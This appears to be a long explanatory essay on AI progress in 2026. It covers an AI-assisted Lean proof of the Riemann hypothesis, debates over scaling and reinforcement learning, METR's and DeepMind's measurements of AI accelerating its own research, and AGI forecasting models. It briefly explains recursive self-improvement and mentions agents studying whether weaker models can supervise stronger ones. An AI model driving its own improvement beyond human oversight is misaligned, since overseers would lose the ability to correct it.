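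On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. He produced the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

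LeCun's formula assumes that mistakes can't be corrected. When a program rejects a bad step immediately, the model can try another, and the length of the argument matters far less. Mistakes do compound where nothing catches them, which helps explain why AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and code, where programs can check the work.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes other AI successes in the six months before the proof. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first somewhat famous problem that such a model had resolved. The Navier–Stokes problem followed in September, and in October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. Few people predicted this pace. Forecasters hadn't expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis until 2035, and the mathematician Terence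 Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted one.

In his latest comment on the subject, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), Marcus calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it brings AGI close. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus doubts that AI could have done it alone. This matters more for how autonomous AI is than for whether it can contribute to very hard reasoning, since mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for 167 years and the only rival proof, by Alessandro Maria Masullo, is an unfinished draft.

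His other objection is harder to answer. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had spent years writing. Medicine and business have nothing like it. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked, and even then may not know why.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a far more alarming conclusion from the proof than Marcus does. They agree that testing is what matters, but disagree about how much important work is testable. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky expects the methods to extend to anything that "you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, goes further than either. *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* (Hindustan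 Times) reports his argument that AI already has enough raw intelligence for nearly every field, and that a lack of specialist knowledge, context and practical know-how has held it back.

METR's results support Marcus's view for now, since models did much worse on its judgement tasks than on its programming tasks. But the models' judgement had improved within a year, so current methods seem to be progressing slowly on judgement without quick feedback, and there isn't yet good evidence that they can't succeed at it.

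### Learning after deployment

LeCun's criticism about memory has held up better, since even GPT-6 Astra retains nothing about a game between runs. Developers get around this by having agents keep notes, which works for facts that can be written down but less well for skills that people learn through practice.

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, which complicates the obvious remedy of continuing to train it on its daily work. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two small open models on mathematics and then tested them on other subjects. When Google's Gemma model learned by imitating worked solutions, it got worse in every other area they tested. Reinforcement learning did less harm, improving performance on some unrelated tasks and reducing it on others. Training on the same mathematics problems often changed the two models'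 performance in opposite directions.

Researchers have tried to build models that update themselves. In 2025 a group at MIT published SEAL, in which a model rewrites a new passage as training material and then trains on it. This raised its accuracy on questions about the passage, without access to the text, from 33.5% to 47%. But as the updates accumulated, the model got worse at what it had learned earlier. An assistant employed for a year would need to retain what it learned, and there is little public evidence that anyone has solved this problem at scale.

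### The physical world

LeCun made his latest challenge two days after the Riemann proof, in reply to Elon Musk's statement that superintelligence had arrived. In a post quoted by NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he wrote that there is still no "level-5" self-driving car, one that can drive anywhere a person can, even though car companies have billions of hours of data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old does without training.

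People replied that the teenager has also had 17 years of experience of the world, and that driverless taxis already carry paying passengers. Both replies are somewhat persuasive, but the taxis operate only in areas their companies have prepared for, so they don't meet LeCun's standard. His explanation, given in Seoul in October, is that code and mathematics consist of fairly predictable sequences, while most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

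Robotics has made some progress with the methods LeCun doubts. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. The robot ran on a model built from a language-and-vision model. It made plenty of mistakes, and tidying a room is a small part of what a child can do. But it used its skills in new places, which robots have traditionally been bad at.

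How much LeCun's argument matters depends on the definition of AGI. The expert panel's test leaves out physical work, so his argument counts against that kind of AGI only if desk work depends on the same physical understanding. Some desk work does, such as planning a building site, but the mathematical results suggest that a good deal of it doesn't.

### Is reinforcement learning the same approach?

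Whether the critics were right also depends on what "scaling" means. If it means training ever-larger models to predict text, they were largely right that it wouldn't be enough, because developers themselves turned to reinforcement learning to teach models to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without that training gained only six points a year.

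Cheng and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning gives a model new ways to reason or makes it use the ones it has more often. They compared a model's success on one attempt with its success when any of 1,024 attempts may count. An invented example with two problems shows why the results can diverge:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 1,024 attempts |
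| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | About 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The model has become more reliable and its range has narrowed. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern often, especially in mathematics. After training, their Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24. But on a planning task called BoxNet, which the untrained model almost never solved, success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a strategy is new, so reinforcement learning may mostly be making rare strategies common. That can still matter a great deal, since a strategy that works once in a thousand attempts is of little use.

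*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the gains from more reinforcement learning compute with an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. Suppose training has raised a model's pass rate from 20% to 40%, halfway to a ceiling of 60%. On a typical curve of this shape, ten times as much compute in total would raise the pass rate to about 56%, and a hundred times as much would raise it to just under 60%. The developer would then need new tasks or a better method, because more compute for the same training would add almost nothing. Some levelling off is unavoidable, since no pass rate can exceed 100%, but a ceiling of 60% would be a limit of the tasks and method.

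Marcus thinks companies have changed more than their training methods. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports his claim that since late 2023 they have surrounded their models with ordinary code while telling the public that they were simply making the models bigger. The code of Anthropic's programming assistant, which leaked in March, ran to more than 500,000 lines, and researchers estimated that 98.4% of them were infrastructure around the basic agent loop. Marcus sees this as the hybrid of neural networks and rules that he had recommended.

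Counting lines of code doesn't show how much each part contributes to the system's performance, though. According to the Infobae column, whose writer builds such systems for companies, until 2025 a model left alone in a loop for ten steps would go off track. Such loops are useful now largely because the models have improved.

In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, restated a hypothesis he had held since 2017, that clever new methods matter much less than compute, data and length of training. Reinforcement learning fits this hypothesis if any neural network trained with ever more compute counts as the same approach. By that definition, the current approach is still producing large gains, and the AAAI respondents' doubts look weaker than they did in early 2025. But if "current approaches" meant only the models and training of that time, the field has already moved on from them,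 and nobody will find out whether the 76% of respondents who doubted them were right.

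## How much is AI speeding up its own development?

AI companies improve their models largely by writing code and running experiments, and AI now helps with both. If that help is already speeding companies up, extrapolating from past progress will give too late a date for general AI. For example, a level of ability six years away at the 2025 pace would be three years away at twice that pace, and less if the pace kept rising.

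The correction may be smaller than this. The past trend relied on training compute growing fivefold a year, and companies may not be able to afford that growth beyond about 2029. If compute growth slows, help from AI might only offset the slowdown.

### How the loop works

The loop behind recursive self-improvement starts with ordinary research work. A model writes the code for an experiment, runs it and reports the result. This lets its developers test more ideas, and the ones that work go into the next model, which is better at the same jobs. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* notes that no current system can build its own successor without a lot of human involvement. Executives nonetheless use the term for today's research, which people run with help from AI.

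The loop speeds up only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Suppose the current generation of models took 12 months to develop, and each new generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before:

- If every generation takes the same amount of work, the next two take 8 months and then about 5.
- If each takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, every generation takes 12 months.
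- If each takes twice as much work, the next two take 16 months and then about 21.

So diminishing returns can slow the loop down even when no input runs short.

Computing power and research judgement can also limit how much AI speeds up its own development. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers need big experiments, and the supply of chips limits how many they can run. Writing code faster doesn't shorten a training run that needs three months of computing, though AI could shorten it by finding a way to train with less computation. Someone also has to decide which ideas to test and notice when a promising result is a fluke. In METR's tests, models were much weaker at this kind of judgement than at programming.

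### When only part of the work gets faster

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, so 2x means twice as fast. It is always tempting to read it as the speed-up of research as a whole. But if coding takes a share *c* of a researcher's time and AI makes it *u* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*u*)

If coding is half of the work and becomes four times as fast, research as a whole becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.125), or 1.6, times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other half of the work would remain, so research would be only twice as fast.

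Google's AlphaEvolve system made one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by only about 1%, according to Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. The calculation evidently took up a small share of the training time, perhaps a twentieth.

The usual reply is that people don't keep doing the same mix of work. When code becomes cheap, researchers use more of it. They might build a tool for inspecting results that nobody would have had time to write before, or try ten versions of an idea instead of arguing about which one to try. Economists often describe this kind of flexibility with a Cobb–Douglas function. When coding and other work matter equally, it makes research output proportional to the square root of (code × other work). Time stays evenly split between the two, but the ceiling disappears:

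| Coding uplift | Research speed-up, fixed mix of work | Research speed-up, flexible mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.41x |
| 4x | 1.6x | 2x |
| 10x | 1.82x | 3.16x |
| 100x | 1.98x | 10x |

The two columns are close at first and then very far apart, so the disagreement matters most for forecasts about much better AI.

Anthropic's code output gives some evidence about which column is closer. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what this would imply for a researcher's total output, and every standard economic model he tried gave more than 2x. An even split and the square-root rule, for example, give √8, or about 2.8x. If coding used to be half the work, the fixed mix can't explain the eightfold rise, because code output could then at most double, as a commenter on Kwa's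 note calculated.

All this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures how much code is written, not how good it is. Another commenter described testing more product ideas in code than before while finding good ones about as often. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Still, the extra code suggests that people have changed how they work, and a ceiling of exactly 2x looks too strict.

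### Timing developers with and without AI

The most careful measurement of how much AI speeds up coding comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial run for METR. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most of the developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

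Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks with AI had taken 19% longer. They believed they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed when they were working at about 0.84 times, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

These developers knew their projects extremely well, so AI had less to add. METR (2025) calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. METR also had an AI agent attempt a few of the same tasks on its own. The agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review.

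The finding of a slowdown is now out of date. METR's later data put the speed-up for developers between 1.04x and 1.2x, and models have improved a lot since then. Trials like this may also understate the benefit as tools get better, because the developers who gain most from AI are the least willing to go without it for half of their tasks. The gap between how fast developers felt and how fast they were still matters, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

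In a spring survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the *value* of their work were lower, between 1.4x and 2x depending on the version of the question, because AI often speeds up tasks of little value, such as polishing an internal chart. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. METR had doubts about the size of these estimates, and its own staff gave the lowest ones.

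### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has surveyed its employees several times, and the productivity gains they report have risen quickly. Heavy users of one model reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of more than 3x, though the researcher Hjalmar Wijk suspected that these figures were inflated, according to LessWrong user wunan. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that 130 employees typically estimated their output at about four times what it would be without AI. By October, users of its best internal model said in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

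METR treats the Slack polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. Anthropic's staff may also overestimate their gains, as the developers in the 2025 trial did. Dividing by the trial's factor of 1.5 would reduce 4x to about 2.7x and 12x to 8x, though there is no reason to expect the same factor to apply.

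In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had already criticised a survey that Anthropic used to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds, but thought the survey did little to support it. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it, a possibility that Anthropic's argument had left out.

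An outside estimate from the same period was much lower than those in the staff surveys. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4x at the start of 2026 and about 1.6x a few months later. It attributed part of the increase to people moving towards the work where AI helps most.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on overall progress comes from the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on November 5. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They saw internal surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and they interviewed about 15 key staff. METR takes no payment from AI companies for such work, though it accepts free use of their models.

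Most of the published case relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering all the evidence it saw, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 times.

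Anthropic's estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was a 1.7x speedup. METR's estimate is higher because it included newer, unreleased models (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October.

METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's use of it was growing no faster than before. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, this means 80% of the extra progress, so without AI's help Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old rate instead of twice. AI would then be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is far below the 12x in the Slack polls, roughly as expected if the polls are inflated and other parts of the work are holding progress back.

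AI can't have caused all of the acceleration from the start. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the spring, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research done "without significant aid" from AI, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*. METR likewise thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. A breakthrough or a burst of hiring could have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think such causes could explain why it had lasted, according to Luisa Rodriguez of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The timing is also consistent with AI having contributed, because the scores began to rise faster around the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours.

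From the same scores, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates an acceleration of only about 1.4x. He allows for the one-time jump in ability that a bigger training run usually brings, because Mythos came from a much bigger run than earlier Claude models. Anthropic's figures from the spring give this some support. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, about five months of progress at the old rate, while the smaller Opus 4.7 was back within the normal range. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had more important reasons for its conclusion, but the scores were the only part Anthropic let it publish.

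Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this caused much of the acceleration visible in public data. He cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer these arguments, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. But another economist, Karthik Tadepalli, examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result and ended up convinced by it.

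METR says its estimate may be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. It says the estimate may also be too low because the index sometimes misses important progress. For instance, mathematics scores had hardly sped up while AI was solving famous open problems. Lewis's objection to the time horizon also applies here, because "two years of progress in one" makes sense only if a one-point gain means the same at the top of the index as at the bottom.

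Outsiders can't check the most important argument. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing this evidence would help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". METR writes that even the full evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and its own researchers disagree about these interpretations.

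Despite all this, the report deserves a good deal of weight, partly because its conclusion surprised METR, which had expected diminishing returns to prevent a large acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who studies these questions full-time, had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic has since told investors that it has crossed its policy threshold for accelerated research. It seems fairly secure that there is some acceleration, but the 80% share is not secure, because it rests mostly on METR's judgement of documents that nobody else can read.

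### Google DeepMind's slower numbers

Three weeks before METR's report, Google DeepMind published a safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model that found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения (2026)* reports that DeepMind consulted 12 senior leaders and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's input. The share of changes that people handed entirely to an agent grew from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

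DeepMind also tracks its models' progress with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. That is 1.3 times as fast, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

In the same week, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping create the next Gemini and that the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of DeepMind in August, partly credited recursive self-improvement for the company's faster progress, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he gave no figure for the size of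 the effect.

DeepMind's and METR's numbers conflict less than the headlines do. DeepMind's increase of 1.3 times is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, and it could be real even though it isn't statistically significant. DeepMind had only about half a year of data after its cut-off, which makes a modest acceleration hard to tell from noise. METR had a full year of data, and Anthropic's increase was larger.

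The two companies may also really differ in how much work they had handed to AI. According to Rodriguez, by August Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year. DeepMind's 11.9% is the share of code changes that people delegated entirely, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but it suggests DeepMind had handed over less. Some of the difference could just as well come from Anthropic catching up.

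Kavukcuoglu spoke six weeks after the safety report and just after the launch of a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, so DeepMind's research may have sped up since the report. Or the pace may be the same and he may only have described it differently. AI can help build the next model, as Brin said, without measurably speeding up the whole process, and the head of a laboratory has no reason to emphasize that distinction when talking to the press about his products. A new value of DeepMind's index, covering the models released since October, would be better evidence than another interview.

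### What still needs people

METR's conclusion about Anthropic is mainly about AI helping people do research. Staff said research was moving faster because people were using AI, and that fully autonomous contributions played a smaller part. McCandlish said AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. At DeepMind, people still choose the research directions, design the experiments and work out why a training run has gone wrong. If the mix of work stayed fixed, those tasks would become the bottleneck.

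AI is beginning to do some of this work. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people had found promising directions just by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which ones worked. Claude's speed partly replaced good judgement about what to try, although somebody still had to recognise the promising result. Anthropic has also had agents run a whole AI safety project, although people chose the problem. The agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem. Two human researchers had made modest progress on it in about a week, and the agents came close to solving it after more than 800 hours of combined work.

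METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress at Anthropic within 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. It expects fully autonomous contributions by AI to play a larger role soon. If they do, extra chips could provide more research labour as well as run more experiments, and the shortage of people who can choose good experiments would matter less than the shortage of chips to run them.

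## How do forecasters turn trends into dates?

Most methods for estimating when general AI might be built extend a trend until it reaches a level the forecaster thinks would be enough. The trend may be in computing power, the length of tasks AI can finish, or how much AI speeds up programmers. Forecasters can measure most of these trends at least roughly, but they mostly have to guess the level, and small changes in the guess can move the date by years.

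### Counting years of failure

One method uses almost no information about AI. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns how much effort went into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked how likely the person should think it is that AGI will be built in the years ahead.

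Laplace's rule of succession, a classic answer, gives an event that has never happened in *n* attempts a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next one. For AGI, it would have given a 50% chance in the first year, which is absurd. Davidson instead looked at groups of comparable cases (reference classes), such as famous mathematical conjectures and ambitious technologies that a serious field was trying to build. He settled on a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. After *n* years of failure, the chance for the next year is then 1/(300 + *n*).

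By the end of 2026 the field has failed for 70 years, so the chance for 2027 is 1 in 370. Multiplying the chances of continued failure gives:

- AGI by 2036: 1 − 369/379 = 2.6%
- AGI by 2050: 1 − 369/393 = 6.1%

The chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2395. Starting from 1 in 100 instead gives a 5.6% chance by 2036, and starting from 1 in 1,000 gives 0.9%.

Davidson's own central estimates were higher, at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, because he also counted researchers and computing power, most of which were added recently. The weakest assumption is the chance of success in the first year, since it depends on which past projects seem comparable to AGI. The method also leaves out everything people have learned from studying AI systems. It was therefore a reasonable starting point in 2021, but someone who knows what GPT-6 Astra can do should revise its estimates substantially.

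### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, also then at Open Philanthropy, had tried in 2020 to use what is known about brains. Her method, known as biological anchors, dates transformative AI, and goes roughly like this:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.
2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that requirement.
3. Project how much computation a developer will be able to afford each year, from chip prices and spending.
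4. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the requirement.

The first step uses biological anchors to estimate how much computation it would take to train a machine. Carlsmith thought that 10^15 operations a second was probably enough to match the human brain's abilities. At that rate, a brain does about 10^24 operations in its first thirty years, which might be enough to train a machine that learns as efficiently as a person. At the other extreme, developers might have to repeat the computation done over the course of evolution. Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems that ever lived did about 10^41 operations.

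Her other anchors fell between these. For several of them, she assumed a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain and estimated how much training it would need. That depends on how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well. Predicting a word gives feedback immediately, but running a company may not give any for years, so learning to run one by trial and error could take millions of times as much computation.

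Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and got a median of around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that a model good at AI research would be enough, and that developers could train one largely on short tasks.

Some of her inputs now look too cautious. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, but it has recently been halving about every 21 months. She also expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, but training costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year.

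The anchors can be combined with newer figures. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 operations in July 2025, and training compute has been growing fivefold a year. If algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, roughly as Cotra assumed, the dates are:

| Requirement with 2020 methods | Date reached if growth continues |
| --- | --- |
| 10^30 operations | Late 2028 |
| 10^33 operations | Mid-2032 |
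| 10^36 operations | Early 2036 |
| 10^41 operations | Early 2042 |

As long as the growth continues, even a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than four years. If spending stops rising in mid-2029, however, developers gain only from better chips and algorithms. The date for 10^33 then moves from mid-2032 to late 2037, and the dates for larger requirements move much further.

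The weakest assumption is that brains are informative about training. Grok 4 was trained with about 500 times the computation a human brain does through childhood and early adulthood, and it was not transformative. This doesn't refute Cotra, who gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight. Still, the estimate could be anywhere between 10^24 and 10^41, so it depends mostly on the forecaster's judgement about the weights.

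### Adding AI's help with research

Cotra's calculation left out the work AI could do in AI research. In 2023 Davidson built a model in which AI gradually takes over economic and research tasks, which speeds up work on chips and algorithms. Forecasters call this approach compute-centric because the amount of effective compute determines which tasks AI can do.

The main inputs are the training requirement for AGI, which he based partly on Cotra's work, and the gap between the effective compute needed to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and the amount needed to automate all of them. His best guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000. The model then simulates progress year by year. Developers invest more as AI becomes more useful, and AI does a growing share of research, which raises effective compute and lets AI do more of the remaining tasks.

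Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year at first. Without help from AI, crossing the gap of four tenfold steps takes four years. If AI's help makes each step take a quarter less time than the one before, the steps take 12, 9, 7 and 5 months, or just under three years in all. That is close to Davidson's median for the time between 20% and 100% automation. He expected AGI around 2040.

The size of the gap is the weakest input, because nobody has measured anything like it. The model also ranks all tasks in one order of difficulty and assumes that AI with enough effective compute for a hard task can also do the easier ones. Today's systems fit this assumption badly because their abilities are uneven.

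### Extending the time horizon

METR's time horizon gave forecasters a measured ability to extend in place of an estimated requirement. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Reaching a month takes log₂(167/27), or 2.6 doublings, and reaching a year takes 6.2:

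| Doubling time | A month of work | A year of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 9 months, in late summer 2027 | 22 months, in autumn 2028 |
| 7 months, the original trend | 18 months, in mid-2028 | 43 months, in mid-2030 |

The weakest assumption is that the doubling time will stay the same, and there are arguments that it could get shorter or longer. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributed the fast doublings to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. It argued that this expansion would slow once the training took up a large part of their computing budgets, and that the seven-month trend would then return, perhaps by the end of 2026. METR's November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet, though METR had also changed the tasks.

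The argument for speeding up is that steady doubling would never let AI match people on jobs of every length. A good professional can take on a job of almost any length, so her horizon is in effect infinite. For AI to match her, its horizon would have to become infinite too, so the trend would have to bend upwards at some point. For example, if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from 3.6 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. A year-long horizon then comes after 17 months, instead of the 22 months it would take with steady doubling.

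This is a good argument that the curve must bend *if* AI reaches full parity with people, but it doesn't show that AI will reach parity or that the bend has started. A short burst of progress can be very misleading. *Over eight months of progress in two* calculated that if the one-month doubling time suggested by the jump to Claude Mythos Preview were real, AI would go from 87-hour tasks to five-year tasks by the end of 2026. But the best public models were at 27 hours in November.

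### Why no horizon length equals AGI

To get a date for AGI from the horizon trend, a forecaster has to choose how long a horizon AGI would need. There is no good way to choose, because an agent's horizon depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that take little effort to check as it is on METR's tasks. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, it is a third to a half as long as on METR's. If those ratios still hold, an agent with a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks has a horizon of about 540 hours on the easily checked tasks and 9 to 14 hours on the company tasks, and none of these figures applies to jobs such as social work.

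The success rate adds to the difficulty. An agent with a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours fails at half of all year-long jobs. If its success rate fell with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.5's, its 80% horizon would be only about 200 hours.

Horizons don't even have a stable relation to the speed of research. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that AI would need about a six-month horizon before it doubled the pace of a company's research and development. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was that the pace of progress had close to doubled, mostly because of AI, when public models' horizons were far below six months. Anthropic's internal models are stronger than its public ones, but probably not by enough to reach a six-month horizon.

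Naam finds that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100. He concedes that exponential growth makes up for large errors. A hundredfold error is 6.6 doublings, which take two years at METR's current pace and almost four at the seven-month pace. But if the gap between benchmarks and real work keeps widening, two more years would not close it.

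### The AI Futures Model in its simple form

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also started from horizons. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, from 2025, extended them to a superhuman coder, an AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The group's later AI Futures Model estimates when an automated coder will arrive, which required its forecasters to pick the horizon such an AI would need. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his requirement for the 80% horizon from three years to one in April 2026 because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The shorter requirement takes 1.6 fewer doublings to reach, which brought the date forward by about six months at the four-month doubling time he was using.

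By August the group had become unhappy with horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it wasn't clear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer coding uplift. Their simple model needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate:

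months until automated coder = *d* × log₂((*T* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Here *u* is the uplift today, *d* is the doubling time of the remainder in months, and *T* is the uplift that an automated coder would give. Kokotajlo's August medians were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is roughly 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

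| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | Automated coder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 7 months | 4.2 | 30 | February 2029 |
| Target is 10x | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Target is 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

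Of the three inputs, the target matters least. Nobody knows the right target, but tripling it makes the predicted date only nine months later. This is the main advantage of forecasting from uplift instead of horizons. The other two inputs, which matter more, come largely from people's estimates of their own productivity.

Turning a trend into a date takes a lot of judgement, as Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time shows. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The uplift above 1x therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. He lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and then to five because colleagues he respects felt that progress was slower. He grants that the staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this affects the growth rate only if the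 bias has been increasing.

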